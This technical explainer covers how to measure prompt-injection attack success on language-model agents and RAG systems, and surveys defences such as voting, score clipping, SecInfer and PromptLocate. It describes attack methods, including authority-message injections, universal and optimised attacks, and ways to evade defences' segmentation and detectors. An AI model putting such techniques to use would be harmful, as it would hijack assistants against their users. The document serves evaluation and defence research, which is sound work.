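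## Judging whether an attack holds on unseen inputs

A fixed text or image attack usually succeeds less often on new surrounding inputs than on the ones used to find it, because the search overfits to those inputs. A sound measurement therefore needs three separate sets of surrounding inputs, one to search for attacks, one to select among them and one to test the selected attack.

The search uses only the search set. If it produces several candidates, the tester compares them on the selection set and keeps the best one. The tester then runs that attack on the test set and reports the result. If the tester changes the attack after seeing the result, the next measurement needs new test inputs.

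Related inputs should all go in the same set. If a tester generates 20 conversations from one template and spreads them over all three sets, the test conversations are not really new. The same applies to several emails from one mailbox.

### Baselines and a ceiling

The tester also needs to know how often the model does what the attacker wants without any attack. *LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested injections hidden in long documents, including code changes that a model had to approve or reject. GPT-4o approved 27% of the changes both without an attack and when the attacker added a plain instruction to approve. A tester who hadn't measured the baseline could report a 27% success rate for an attack that apparently had no effect.

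A plain instruction, with no search behind it, is a useful second baseline because it shows how much the search adds.

To estimate the ceiling, the tester runs an informed attack on the same test inputs, under the same limits. A search can miss the best informed attack, so each one should start from the fixed attack and keep it unless it finds something better. The tester should then run the chosen attack again, because a text can score best by luck when results are noisy. If a separate search for every test input is impractical, the tester can compare both attacks on a random 50 of them.

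### Two gaps and what they diagnose

Suppose a fixed attack succeeds on 90% of search inputs and 60% of test inputs, and an informed attack succeeds on 85% of the test inputs. Two differences are worth reporting:

- generalisation gap = fixed attack on search inputs − fixed attack on test inputs = 30 points
- context gap = informed attack on test inputs − fixed attack on test inputs = 25 points

A large generalisation gap means the search overfitted, so searching over more, or more varied, surrounding inputs might find a stronger attack. The context gap estimates what the attacker loses by not knowing *u*, but only if both searches came close to their best possible attacks.

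| Fixed, search inputs | Fixed, test inputs | Informed, test inputs | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | High | The fixed search overfitted |
| Low | Low | High | No single attack suits all the inputs, or the fixed search was too weak |
| Low | Low | Low | The model resists these attacks, or both searches were too weak |
| High | High | Lower than fixed | The informed search was too weak |

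A tester can distinguish between the two explanations in the second row by dividing the surrounding inputs into groups, such as short and long conversations, and searching for a separate attack for each group. If these attacks work but a longer search over all the inputs still fails, the groups probably need different attacks.

### Other topics, lengths and sources

The tester should repeat the final measurement on inputs that differ in a known way from the stand-in distribution *Q*, because an attack can have a small generalisation gap on inputs from *Q* and still fail in use.

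*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (January 2025) reports how well attacks worked on tasks that were not used to develop them. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, and the UK AI Security Institute developed attacks on an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using a random subset of AgentDojo's office tasks. On held-out office tasks, the strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest existing one. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's banking, travel and messaging environments, which suggests that an attacker may not need detailed knowledge of the target's environment.

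The length of the input can greatly change how often an attack succeeds. Liu and colleagues attacked a version of Llama that its developers had trained to resist injections, and asked it to review academic papers. The attack never succeeded when the model read only the abstract, and succeeded 2% of the time when it read two more sections. For full papers, the success rate is 78% in one table and 100% in another. The 78% equals the average over the benchmark's four tasks, so 100% may be the correct figure for papers. In either case, a test on abstracts alone would have made the model look safe.

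An attack's success rate can also depend on whether the test documents are real or synthetic. An injection posing as a message from someone in authority succeeded every time on CVs written by GPT-5, but only 42% of the time on real CVs. In the other three tasks, it succeeded at least as often on real documents as on synthetic ones, so a tester can't assume that synthetic inputs always overstate the success rate.

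Transfer tests are easier to interpret when they change one thing at a time. Chen and colleagues changed the user's task, the attacker's goal and the application all at once when they tested how well AutoInject's endings transferred. That is a demanding test, but if the score had been low, they could not have told which change caused it.

### How precise a success rate is

Even a well-designed test measures only a sample. Suppose the tester chose the attack before seeing *n* independent test inputs. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that the measured rate differs from the true rate by *t* or more is at most 2e^(−2*nt*²). Setting this to 5% gives

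*t* = √( ln(2/0.05) / (2*n*) ).

With 500 inputs, *t* is about 6 percentage points, so a measured rate of 60% gives a 95% interval from 54% to 66%. With 20 inputs, *t* is 30 points, and the interval runs from 30% to 90%.

This bound holds for any success rate, but it is wider than necessary for rates near 0% or 100%. If an attack succeeds on 10 of 500 inputs, Hoeffding's interval is 0% to 8%, while the Wilson interval, a standard choice for proportions, is 1.1% to 3.6%. If an attack never succeeds in *n* tests, the upper 95% limit on its true rate is about 3/*n*, which is 0.6% for 500 inputs. For 20 inputs, the exact limit is 14%.

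The usual 95% confidence interval, the measured rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, has zero width when the attack never succeeds in testing, as if the test had proved that the true rate is exactly zero. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against this formula for tests with fewer than a few hundred items and offers Bayesian methods instead.

#### Choosing the best of several attacks

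If a tester runs 20 attacks on the same 500 inputs and reports the best, the interval has to allow for luck in the choice. Dividing the 5% error probability among the 20 attacks gives

*t* = √( ln(2 × 20/0.05) / (2 × 500) ),

or about 8 points. The tester could instead use 250 of the inputs to choose the attack and the other 250 to measure it, which gives nearly 9 points.

The correction assumes that the tester listed all 20 attacks before seeing the results. An automated search has no such list because it bases each new text on the scores of earlier ones. The simplest remedy is to test on inputs that the search did not use.

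Selecting which attacks to include can change the measured success rate a lot. In one experiment on transferring attacks between models, *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* included only attacks that had already succeeded at least once on the original model. These attacks succeeded on that model 61.3% of the time, while the average over all cases in the study was 23.0%. The selection made sense for studying transfer, but 61.3% is not an estimate of how often the search works.

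#### Inputs that resemble each other

Suppose the 500 test conversations come from 25 templates, with 20 from each, and the results within a template have a correlation of 0.3. The number of independent inputs they are worth is

500 / (1 + (20 − 1) × 0.3) ≈ 75.

Using 75 in Hoeffding's formula widens the interval from about 6 points either way to about 16. Generating more conversations from the same 25 templates hardly helps, because even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only 25/0.3, or about 83, independent conversations. Using 100 templates to generate 500 conversations would give the equivalent of about 227.

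Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured this effect on ordinary language-model tests. On a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the standard error was 3.05 times as large when it allowed for shared passages as when it treated every question as independent. On a mathematics test with 250 problems, each in ten languages, the ratio was 1.88.

Running the same input several times is also no substitute for new inputs. With *n* inputs and *K* runs of each, the variance of the measured rate is

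(variance between inputs + average variance within an input / *K*) / *n*.

Repeated runs reduce only the second term, the variance between runs on the same input. In Miller's example, the inputs' success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Running every input twice reduces the total variance by a third, and four runs reduce it by half, but no number of runs can reduce it by more than two-thirds.

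NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (February 2026) separates performance on a fixed set of test items from performance on the wider population of similar items. Enough repeated runs can establish the success rate on 500 particular conversations almost exactly, but a tester interested in other people's conversations needs the wider interval for the whole population. *evalci* (2026) provides a free Python library for calculating intervals from a table of individual results.

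### What the average hides

An attack with a 2% success rate might work 2% of the time on every input, or every time on one input in 50 and never on the others. If the tester runs each of 500 inputs once, both attacks produce about 10 successes. Running each input ten times distinguishes them. In the first case, about 18% of inputs have at least one success, and hardly any have more than two. In the second, 2% of inputs have ten successes and the rest have none.

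An attacker who can identify such a group may succeed far more often than the average. For example, if the vulnerable users are those who write to their assistant in Portuguese, an attacker who emails only Portuguese speakers will succeed nearly every time.

CAISI also found that success rates varied widely with the attacker's goal. Its attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average over five goals, which ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing and deleting the user's files. When CAISI tried each attack 25 times, the average rose only to 80%. It would have been nearly 100% if every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, so some combinations of goal and task must have been much harder than others.

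Alongside the mean, a tester should therefore report:

- the success rate for each group of users that an attacker could target, with the number of test inputs and an interval
- the share of inputs on which the attack succeeds in at least half of the runs, and the share on which it never succeeds
- the success rate for each of the attacker's goals, since some cause much more harm than others

The tester should choose the groups before looking at the results. With 25 independent inputs, a group's measured rate has a confidence interval of 27 percentage points either way, so the worst of 20 such groups will probably look bad partly by chance. If one group stands out, the tester should measure it again on newly generated inputs.

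#### Low rates at scale

An attacker who sends the same email to many people needs only some of them to be vulnerable. With a 2% success rate and 100 independent users, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%.

If the 2% came from 10 successes in 500 tests, the Wilson interval for the rate implies a chance between about 67% and 97%.

The calculation assumes that the users' results are independent. If all 100 work for one company with the same settings, the attack might succeed on all of them or none. The expected number of victims is still two, but the chance of at least one victim could be as low as 2%, in which case all 100 users would be victims.

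Safety at a large scale is very hard to prove by testing. To keep the chance of an attack succeeding against any of 10,000 independent users below 5%, its success rate would have to be below about 1 in 195,000. Even if the attack never succeeded in testing, a tester would need nearly 600,000 independent inputs to show with 95% confidence that the rate is that low.

### The cost of not knowing the task

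Two studies from 2026 compare fixed attacks with informed ones. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, from ETH Zürich, uses 80 AgentDojo cases from four environments, with five user tasks and four attacker goals in each. The case-specific attacks came from a separate search for each case. The universal attacks used the same opening and ending in every case, and only the attacker's goal, placed between the two, changed.

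The universal search used 18 cases from the office, banking and messaging environments, and none from travel. The researchers repeated each search four times and ran each resulting attack six times. They used greedy coordinate gradient and TAP. Either GPT-5 or GPT-5-mini wrote TAP's attack texts.

| Target | Search method | Case-specific attacks | Universal attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | TAP, with GPT-5 as writer | 44.6% | 45.2% |
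| Qwen3-4B | TAP, with GPT-5-mini as writer | 36.6% | 10.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | Greedy coordinate gradient | 23.0% | 24.1% |
| GPT-5 | TAP, with GPT-5 as writer | 4.5% | 4.7% |
| GPT-5 | TAP, with GPT-5-mini as writer | 2.8% | 0.4% |

When GPT-5 wrote the attack texts, not knowing the user's task did not measurably reduce their success. When GPT-5-mini wrote them, the universal attacks on Qwen3-4B did 26 points worse than the case-specific ones. The targets and cases were the same, so a tester with only GPT-5-mini would have greatly overestimated how much the attacker's not knowing the task protected the model.

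The case-specific results are not a true ceiling, since the best informed attack can't do worse than the best fixed one. They likely fell short partly because of errors by the judge, a language model that scored each attempt during the TAP searches. On Qwen3-4B, only 52.3% of the attacks it judged successful actually succeeded. A case-specific search stopped once a text scored well enough on its one case, so it could easily stop at a text that didn't work. A universal search needed good scores on 80% of its 18 cases. The researchers suggest that searching over many tasks may also help a search avoid getting stuck on a poor solution.

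The averages for GPT-5 were almost equal, but across the four searches, the case-specific attacks succeeded at least once on about 14% of cases, compared with 30% for the universal attacks. The case-specific attacks were therefore more reliable on the cases where they worked.

The 80 cases include some that the universal search had used, so the travel tasks are the best test of generalisation. The universal TAP attacks did almost as well on travel as on the search cases with Qwen3-4B, but never succeeded on travel with GPT-5. The researchers interpret this failure as overfitting to the environments in the search, but the travel tasks may be harder, since a plain instruction almost never worked on them even with Qwen3-4B. Testing a strong informed attack on the same tasks would help distinguish these explanations.

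Liu and colleagues made a similar comparison with documents of thousands to tens of thousands of tokens. They generated 100 documents for each of four tasks and attacked Llama-3.1-8B with greedy coordinate gradient. The per-document attack tuned the injected text to each document, while the reusable attack tuned one separator, a string placed between the document and the injected instruction.

| Task | No attack | Authority message, no search | Reusable attack | Per-document attack |
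|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper review | 3% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| CV screening | 7% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Email summary | 0% | 70% | 71% | 81% |
| Code review | 13% | 87% | 87% | 92% |

Even a plain instruction succeeded every time on the paper and CV tasks, so they can't measure the value of knowing the document. On the other two tasks, knowing the document added 10 and 5 points. The reusable attack was at most 1 point better than the authority message, which needed no search. That message also averaged 61% on the much newer GPT-5.6, compared with 8% without an attack.

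With only 100 emails, even the 10-point difference is uncertain. Both attacks used the same emails, so a tester can compare the results email by email, as Miller recommends for comparing models. If the per-document attack succeeded on all 71 emails where the reusable one did, plus ten more, the 95% interval would be about 6 points either way. If the attacks had used separate samples, it would be about 12 points either way, which includes zero.

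*LongPIBench* also doesn't report using separate documents to tune and test the reusable attack. If the search used some of the test documents, the 71% and 87% may be higher than they would be on new documents.

The two studies therefore give some evidence that an attacker with a good search loses little by not knowing the task or document. They do not show that the loss is always small, because a stronger search that used this knowledge might have widened the gap. In both studies, the attacker also knew what kind of task to expect, and the attack did not have to refer to a secret hidden in the conversation, as the Gemini attacks did.

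### What a failed search proves

If an attack text fails on all 500 independent test inputs, the tester can be fairly confident that it would succeed on less than 0.6% of similar inputs. A different text might still succeed more often. No confidence interval covers that possibility, because the uncertainty comes from the search for an attack text and not from the sample of inputs.

The error can be large. *Climbing the Hill* (Yin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports that two existing search methods never succeeded against GPT-5.6-Luna or GPT-5.6-Terra on AgentDyn, a benchmark of agent tasks. A third method succeeded within ten attempts on 93.8% of cases against Luna and 45.0% against Terra.

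Access to the model's parameters doesn't guarantee a strong search. In the ETH Zürich study, a version of greedy coordinate gradient that proposed random token changes succeeded about 33% of the time on Qwen3-4B's messaging and office tasks, compared with about 25% for the version that used gradients. A gradient search may therefore fail only because the gradients guided it poorly.

People also find attacks that automated searches miss. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a public contest in which more than 400 participants made over 250,000 attempts to attack 13 models and succeeded at least once against each model. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), the research paper on the contest, reports a family of 63 nearly identical texts that worked for 21 of the 41 harmful behaviours and on 9 models.

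A failed search is still some evidence of robustness if several different methods fail, each has a large budget, and the same methods succeed on comparable models. The tester should report the methods, the number of queries and the model that wrote the attacks. Texts that worked on other models are also worth trying, starting with those that worked on more robust models. In the contest, these were especially likely to work on the less robust ones.

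## Making a model robust when part of its input is hostile

Failing to find an attack doesn't prove that none exists, but some defences let the defender prove a limit on what any attack can do. If the system restricts how far the attacker's part of the input can change the output, that limit covers every attack, including one that an informed attacker tailors to *u*. Other defences have no such proof, so confidence in them depends on how hard people have tried to break them.

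### Capping the influence of the controlled part

In the one-number model, where the output is yes when *a* + *u* is above 0, raising *a* from 0 to 2 increases the share of yes answers from 16% to 84%. If the system caps *a* at 0.5, the best attack succeeds Φ(−0.5), or 31%, of the time. The extra 15 percentage points come from surrounding inputs *u* between −0.5 and 0, where the output was already close to yes. When *u* is below −0.5, even an attacker who knows *u* can't get a yes.

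The cap can cause errors if the controlled part sometimes carries honest information. Suppose an honest party has a genuine value of *a* = 2, and yes is the correct answer whenever the true total is above 0. The model answers yes in 84% of these cases without the cap but only 31% with it, so the capped model gives the wrong answer in 53% of them. If honest values are normally distributed around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.25, however, only 2.3% exceed the cap, and it does little harm. A cap therefore suits a product description that should only slightly adjust a ranking, but not an email that the user wants summarised, because nearly all the information is in the email.

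In a neural network, limiting the values of *a* doesn't necessarily limit its influence. Even when Pang and colleagues kept the attacking party's changes within bounds, many of its inputs still controlled the prediction. A more reliable cap applies to the model's score. Let *s(u)* be the score without the controlled part and *s(a, u)* the score with it. The system can then use

*s(u)* + clip( *s(a, u)* − *s(u)*, −*c*, *c* ),

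where clip cuts off any difference beyond *c* in either direction.

If the model outputs yes for scores above 0, an attack can turn a no into a yes only when *s(u)* is between −*c* and 0. A tester can sample surrounding inputs and count how many have scores in this range without running any attack. If 40 of 500 do, the best attack adds at most about 8 percentage points to the share of yes answers, subject to sampling error.

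This method takes two model calls and needs a model that gives sensible scores when *a* is missing. It also needs a numerical output, because a paragraph or an action has no single number to clip.

### Processing the parts separately and voting

When several parties each supply a part, the defender can process every part alone and take a vote among the answers. Each party then controls only the votes from its own parts. Suppose that with honest parts the leading answer would get *A* votes and the runner-up *B*. The worst a hostile part can do is take one vote from the leader and give it to the runner-up, which reduces the margin by 2. With *k* hostile parts, the margin is at least

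(*A* − *k*) − (*B* + *k*) = *A* − *B* − 2*k*,

so the answer stands if the leader's margin exceeds 2*k* votes. With 10 passages and 1 hostile, a 7 to 3 vote is safe because the worst possible result is 6 to 4. A 6 to 4 vote is not safe, because it could become a 5 to 5 tie.

The rule also works for the votes the defender sees. With a count of 7 to 3 and at most one hostile passage, the same answer would have won if that passage had been honest. The proof holds whatever the hostile passage contains, so the defender needs only a limit on *k*, not a stand-in distribution.

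#### Image patches

A certified defence comes with a proof of this kind. To defend against a printed patch, a classifier can look at narrow vertical strips of the image separately and cast one vote per strip for the label. Suppose an image is 32 pixels wide and the classifier reads strips 4 pixels wide, one starting at each column and wrapping around at the edge. A patch 5 pixels wide touches 4 + 5 − 1 = 8 of the 32 strips. Each changed vote can reduce the winning label's margin by at most 2, so the patch cannot change the label if the margin exceeds 16 votes, as in a vote of 25 to 7.

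With narrower strips, the patch can change fewer votes, but each strip shows less of the object, so the classifier makes more mistakes on ordinary images. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) say in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* that popular certified image classifiers can lose 10–20% or more of their accuracy on unattacked ImageNet photographs.

#### Retrieved passages

Xiang and colleagues applied voting to retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search fetches passages and a language model answers from them. Their defence, RobustRAG, gives the model one passage at a time and, for multiple-choice questions, takes a majority vote among the resulting answers.

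Free-text replies are harder to count because the same answer can be worded differently, as in "Everest" and "the highest mountain is Everest". RobustRAG extracts the keywords from each reply, counts each keyword once per reply, and discards the rare ones. It then asks the model to answer from the remaining keywords, without seeing the passages again. For short answers, a keyword has to appear in at least 3 replies or 20% of them, whichever is fewer. With ten replies, the threshold is two, so one hostile passage can't introduce a keyword that no other reply contains. If only five passages produce a reply, the threshold drops to one, and a keyword from a single hostile passage can survive.

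To certify a question, the researchers work out which keywords an attacker could push above or below the threshold. They run the model on every combination of these keywords and record the worst answer. If more than about 15 keywords are in doubt, they treat the question as having no guarantee.

The table shows results for a Llama 2 model given 10 passages from Google Search, one of which the attacker controls. Each question set has 100 questions, and there are 50 biographies. The certified column gives the performance the defence guarantees whatever the hostile passage contains.

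| Task | No defence, no attack | RobustRAG, no attack | RobustRAG, certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice (RealtimeQA) | 79% | 78% | 69% |
| Short answers (RealtimeQA) | 61% | 64% | 34% |
| Short answers (Natural Questions) | 57% | 56% | 31% |
| Biographies, score out of 100 | 71.8 | 62.2 | 46.4 |

The defence barely lowers accuracy on the questions, but it lowers scores on the biographies by about 10 points. Its guarantee is much weaker for free text than for multiple choice. On the RealtimeQA short answers, certified accuracy is 34%, but accuracy was 64% under the attacks that the researchers tried, so the true worst case is somewhere between the two. The weaker guarantee may partly reflect how hard it is to prove anything about free text.

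For the biographies, Xiang and colleagues also tried having the model read each passage alone, then adding up the probabilities it gives each possible next word. If the top word does not lead by enough, the system uses the word the model would choose without any passages. One version of this method scored 70.6 without an attack, close to the undefended model, but its guaranteed score fell to about 39.

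The guarantee weakens as the attacker controls more passages, and disappears when they control five of the ten. RobustRAG also took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as ordinary RAG on another model, Mistral-7B. The slowdown is much less than tenfold because each call reads only one passage.

#### When the answer needs several passages

Processing passages separately produces no useful votes when the answer requires combining them. For example, if a user asks where the founder of a company was born, one passage might name the founder and another give that person's birthplace. Xiang and colleagues leave such questions to future work and suggest splitting them into simpler ones. The guarantees would then have to hold at every step. If two steps each had an independent 69% chance of being certified, both would be certified only 48% of the time.

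Another option is to put several passages in each group. With Mistral-7B, groups of three eliminated a 7-point accuracy loss on the RealtimeQA short answers. But ten passages make only four such groups, and one hostile passage can spoil a whole group. If all four groups produce answers, the 2*k* rule requires a unanimous vote.

*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lets the groups overlap. It forms every possible subset of *n* passages and represents each subset as a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. It then chooses the subset at the centre of the smallest region that contains more than half of the subsets. This can work only if most subsets contain no hostile passage, so larger subsets combine more information but tolerate fewer hostile passages. With 10 passages, the method can tolerate at most four hostile ones when *n* is 1, two when *n* is 2, and one when *n* is 3.

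Tan and colleagues prove a limit on how far an attack can move the chosen representation, but the proof doesn't guarantee a correct answer. They report 71% accuracy and a 1% attack success rate on one dataset when 20% of the retrieved passages were hostile. The method mainly targets false information, not injected instructions.

Some newer defences did better than RobustRAG in tests. In *RAGSentinel* (2026), an attack with false passages succeeded 38% of the time on an undefended Llama 3.1 model, 6% with RobustRAG and 3% with the new method. *ReliabilityRAG* (2025) also uses the search engine's ranking or other signs of a document's reliability. This helps if attackers struggle to reach the top results, but Xiang and colleagues avoided relying on rankings because attackers can manipulate them.

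None of these methods helps much when a mail assistant reads a single email. No other email contains the same information, so there is nothing to outvote the attacker.

### Verifying a whole batch at once

Voting also fails against a universal perturbation, because a faint pattern over the whole image affects every strip. The defender can instead try to prove that no pattern within the size limit would make the network misclassify many images. For each image, a verifier calculates a range that contains every output the network could produce under any allowed pattern. If the correct label has the highest score throughout that range, no allowed pattern can make the network misclassify that image.

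Certifying each image separately lets the attacker use a different pattern for each one, which is an informed attack. This gives a valid upper bound on the damage from one shared pattern, but the bound can be far too high. Suppose the network misreads one image only if a certain pixel rises by at least 5, and another only if the same pixel falls by at least 5. If changes of up to 10 are allowed, neither image can be certified, so the bound is two errors, even though a single shared pattern can cause at most one.

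Relational verification avoids this by reasoning about several runs of the network together. Suppose a unit outputs its input when the input is positive and 0 otherwise. It receives 1 + *v* for one image and 3 + *v* for another, where *v* is the effect of the shared pattern and lies between −2 and 2. If we consider the runs separately, the outputs range from 0 to 3 and from 1 to 5, so the second could be anything from 2 below the first to 5 above it. But *v* is the same in both runs, so the second output is always between 1 and 2 above the first. This narrower range makes the calculations in later layers more precise.

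Some earlier relational verifiers linked only the inputs of a network's different runs. *Relational DNN Verification With Cross Executional Bound Refinement* (Banerjee and Singh, 2024) also uses the links between runs at every layer, and reports large gains in precision.

Verifiers still produce false alarms, because the ranges they calculate include outputs that the network could never produce. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard remedy, which is to split a problem into simpler cases. For example, the verifier may treat positive and negative inputs to a unit separately. The unit is linear in each case, so the ranges are tighter. An earlier system, RABBit, applies this method to universal perturbations.

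Fukuda and colleagues instead split on the difference between the same unit's values in two runs. Their system solved more of 817 problems, in less time, than methods that split on individual units. But these problems concerned global robustness, which requires similar inputs anywhere in a region to produce similar outputs, so the results don't measure how well the method would limit a universal perturbation's damage to a batch.

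The number of cases limits how far this approach scales. Splitting 20 units into two cases each can produce more than a million combinations, although a good verifier resolves many of them early. A larger batch also needs more copies of the network. Fukuda and colleagues used standard benchmarks for aircraft collision avoidance, handwritten digits, small photographs and traffic signs. An email is much harder to handle this way, because the attacker can write almost anything and the allowed changes don't form a small numerical range.

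Verifying many randomly chosen batches gives a cautious estimate of a fixed attack's success rate, even though a proof for one batch doesn't directly cover other images. The worst pattern for a batch is at least as damaging to that batch as the best fixed attack, which has to work on all images. The average worst-case damage across random batches is therefore an upper bound on the fixed attack's success rate, apart from sampling error.

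### Training on fixed attacks

Adversarial training can use either fixed or informed attacks. Let damage(θ, *a*, *u*) be the model's own training loss, which is high when it answers wrongly, and let θ be its parameters. Training against a fixed attack means solving

min over θ of max over *a* in *A* of E[ damage(θ, *a*, *u*) ].

The inner problem finds the one attack that does the most damage on average over surrounding inputs, and the outer problem changes the model to reduce that damage. Ordinary adversarial training solves

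min over θ of E[ max over *a* in *A* of damage(θ, *a*, *u*) ],

where the attack can differ for each *u*. A model that really resists the best informed attacks also resists fixed ones, but the reverse need not be true. Training against fixed attacks may leave the model more accurate on normal inputs, because it has to resist less.

Training against a fixed attack also takes less computation than ordinary adversarial training. If an informed search takes ten steps, ordinary adversarial training needs ten extra gradient calculations for each batch. Training against a fixed attack can keep the same *a* from one batch to the next and improve it by one step each time. In 2018, Shafahi and colleagues reported that this took roughly twice as much computation as normal training for image classifiers.

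If the search for attacks keeps only one at a time, the model may learn to resist that attack but lose its resistance to earlier ones. Mixing old attacks into each training batch reduces this risk, but the model can still fail against a kind of attack that the search never finds.

In practice, adversarial training often fails to stop new attacks, as it did with Pang and colleagues' models and with Gemini 2.5.

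Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SecInfer*, found the same weakness in an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model trained with Meta-SecAlign, a method that uses examples with and without injected instructions. They tested it on six kinds of task, including news classification and answering questions about a text. A handwritten attack that combines several known tricks succeeded about 70% of the time on average against the ordinary model and never against the trained one. But attacks optimised with greedy coordinate gradient succeeded 47% of the time against the trained model, compared with 73% against the ordinary one. The trained model's average score on the user's tasks also fell from 59% to 3%.

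The attacker in the optimised test knew the user's instruction and the model's parameters, and therefore had an advantage over someone writing one text for unknown conversations. The 47% shows that the perfect result against the handwritten attack was misleading, but it doesn't measure how well a fixed attack would work.

### Separating instructions from data

Traditional software has a similar problem. In an SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a form that expects ordinary data, such as a name. Programmers can prevent this by making the database treat the form's contents strictly as data. In *PromptLocate*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out that this is much harder with a language model, which has no clear definition of either "instruction" or "data".

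The simplest defences change how the system presents the text. Liu and colleagues tested several against the handwritten attack on the ordinary Llama 3.1 model. The table gives averages over the six tasks.

| Defence | Score on the user's task, no attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 70% |
| Put markers around the data | 50% | 62% |
| Repeat the user's instruction after the data | 53% | 77% |
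| Tell the model to ignore instructions in the data | 45% | 66% |
| Paraphrase the data | 30% | 14% |

Only paraphrasing greatly reduced the attack's success, and it also removed much of what the model needed to do the task. Repeating the user's instruction made the attack more successful on average. The attack was fixed in advance and not adapted to any of these defences, so even these poor results may overstate how well the defences protect the model.

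A system can also enforce separation outside the model by restricting the actions the model may take. For example, if the user asks for a summary of an email, the system can block the model from sending messages. This would stop the attack on Gemini's summaries however persuasive the email was. The restriction limits what the attacker's part of the input can do, even though the model's output has no score to clip.

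Such a policy has to suit the user's request. If the user asks for a reply to the email, the assistant needs permission to send one, and an attacker may be able to misuse that permission. Jia and colleagues note that writing the right policy is especially hard when tasks change. A policy on actions also can't help when the attacker is targeting the assistant's output, as when a planted instruction makes a review summary call a product useless.

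### Sampling several answers

SecInfer asks the model for five answers to the same request. For each one, it randomly chooses a system prompt that encourages a particular way of reasoning, such as working step by step or interpreting the question differently. It then selects an answer according to the user's original task:

- If the task has a fixed set of answers, it discards replies outside that set and takes a majority vote.
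- If the answer is free text, it groups replies with similar meanings, picks one from each group, and asks a second language model which best fits the user's instruction.

Unlike RobustRAG, SecInfer includes the hostile text in the model's input for every reply, so one attack can corrupt all five replies and the 2*k* rule gives no guarantee. With a plain majority vote among sampled answers, the handwritten attack still succeeded 41% of the time on average. SecInfer reduced this to 0%, largely because it can choose a single good reply over four bad ones.

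The optimised attack succeeded against SecInfer less than 1% of the time, but the average score on the user's tasks fell to 40%, compared with 58% without an attack. Using the model trained with Meta-SecAlign to produce the five replies kept the attack's success rate at 0% and raised the score under attack to 55%. On AgentDojo, SecInfer reduced attack success from 21% to 2% and hardly changed the share of tasks that the agent completed. Each request took 0.61 seconds instead of 0.09, or 0.22 seconds when five processors worked in parallel.

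#### Attacks designed for SecInfer

Liu and colleagues designed six attacks in which the attacker knows how SecInfer works. In some, the attacker told the model not to reason or tried to deceive the second model. In others, the attacker didn't know which system prompts the defender would use, so optimised the injected text over several at once. The defender's hidden prompts are then part of the surrounding input *u*, and the attacker has to use a stand-in distribution for them.

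None of the six attacks succeeded more than 6% of the time on any task. But in news classification, where SecInfer normally scored 86%, the attack that guessed the system prompts reduced the score to 52%, and the same attack with the real prompts reduced it to 3%. An attacker who only wants to stop the assistant from working can therefore succeed. Keeping the prompts secret gives some protection, which a defender would lose by copying the ones in the paper.

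The main tests also favoured SecInfer, because the attacker's task was of a different kind from the user's. A reply of "spam" is easy to reject when the user asked for a news category. When both tasks were to judge whether a text was positive or negative, SecInfer reduced attack success only from 90% to 79%. An instruction to recommend a job candidate is similarly difficult to reject, because a recommendation is also a normal answer to the employer's question.

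### Locating the injected text

PromptLocate is designed to find and remove the attacker's text so that the model can use the rest. It runs after a detector has flagged an input and works in three steps.

First, it divides the text into segments. It starts a new segment after each sentence and between neighbouring words whose meanings differ enough, as measured by a language model's embeddings.

Second, PromptLocate looks for injected instructions using a detector trained on short pieces of text. The detector asks a language model to repeat a secret key and ignore the text that follows. If the model fails to repeat the key, the text probably contains an instruction that interfered with this task. PromptLocate finds the earliest segment at which the text so far triggers the detector, removes that segment, and repeats until the remaining text passes. Each test halves the number of possible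 segments, so finding one among 16 takes four tests.

Third, it looks for data that accompanies the attacker's instruction, such as a sentence for the model to classify. It uses a small language model to check whether a suspicious passage makes the text after it less probable. If so, the passage probably doesn't belong there.

Testing segments in groups matters because the detector misses 63% of contaminated segments when it checks them one at a time. Jia and colleagues also tested an attack split across three consecutive product reviews. When it checked each review separately, the same detector missed 32% of the hostile reviews and wrongly flagged 44% of the honest ones. With PromptLocate's group search, both rates were 2% or less.

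On a benchmark with seven kinds of task, removing the text that PromptLocate found reduced the handwritten attack's success rate from 50% to 7%. Even perfect removal may not reduce the measured rate to zero, because the model's own mistakes sometimes match the answer the attacker wanted. On AgentDojo, the attack success rate fell from 65% to 0% in banking and from 92% to 5% in messaging. With the cleaned text, the model usually kept at least 85% of its normal performance on the user's task, though only about 80% in messaging. The process took about 11 seconds per input on a modest graphics processor.

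#### Attacks designed for PromptLocate

Jia and colleagues designed eight attacks for an attacker who knows how PromptLocate works. Four interfered with the segmentation, for example by adding full stops or by using linking words to join the injected text to legitimate text. Two optimised the text to evade the detector, and two reversed the usual order of instruction and data or mixed in legitimate sentences. These attacks succeeded between 14% and 45% of the time before PromptLocate removed the injected text, and between 3% and 9% afterwards. Hiding the text also weakened the attacks, since all eight were less effective than the ordinary attack even before removal.

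These tests assume that the system has already detected the attack. If the attacker fools the first detector, PromptLocate never runs. Liu and colleagues tested the detector and PromptLocate together against text optimised to control the Llama model. The attack succeeded 3% of the time on average and up to 10% on news classification. False alarms also lowered the score on clean news articles from 79% to 73%. The attacker had not optimised the text to fool the detector, so text optimised against both the model and the detector could succeed more often.

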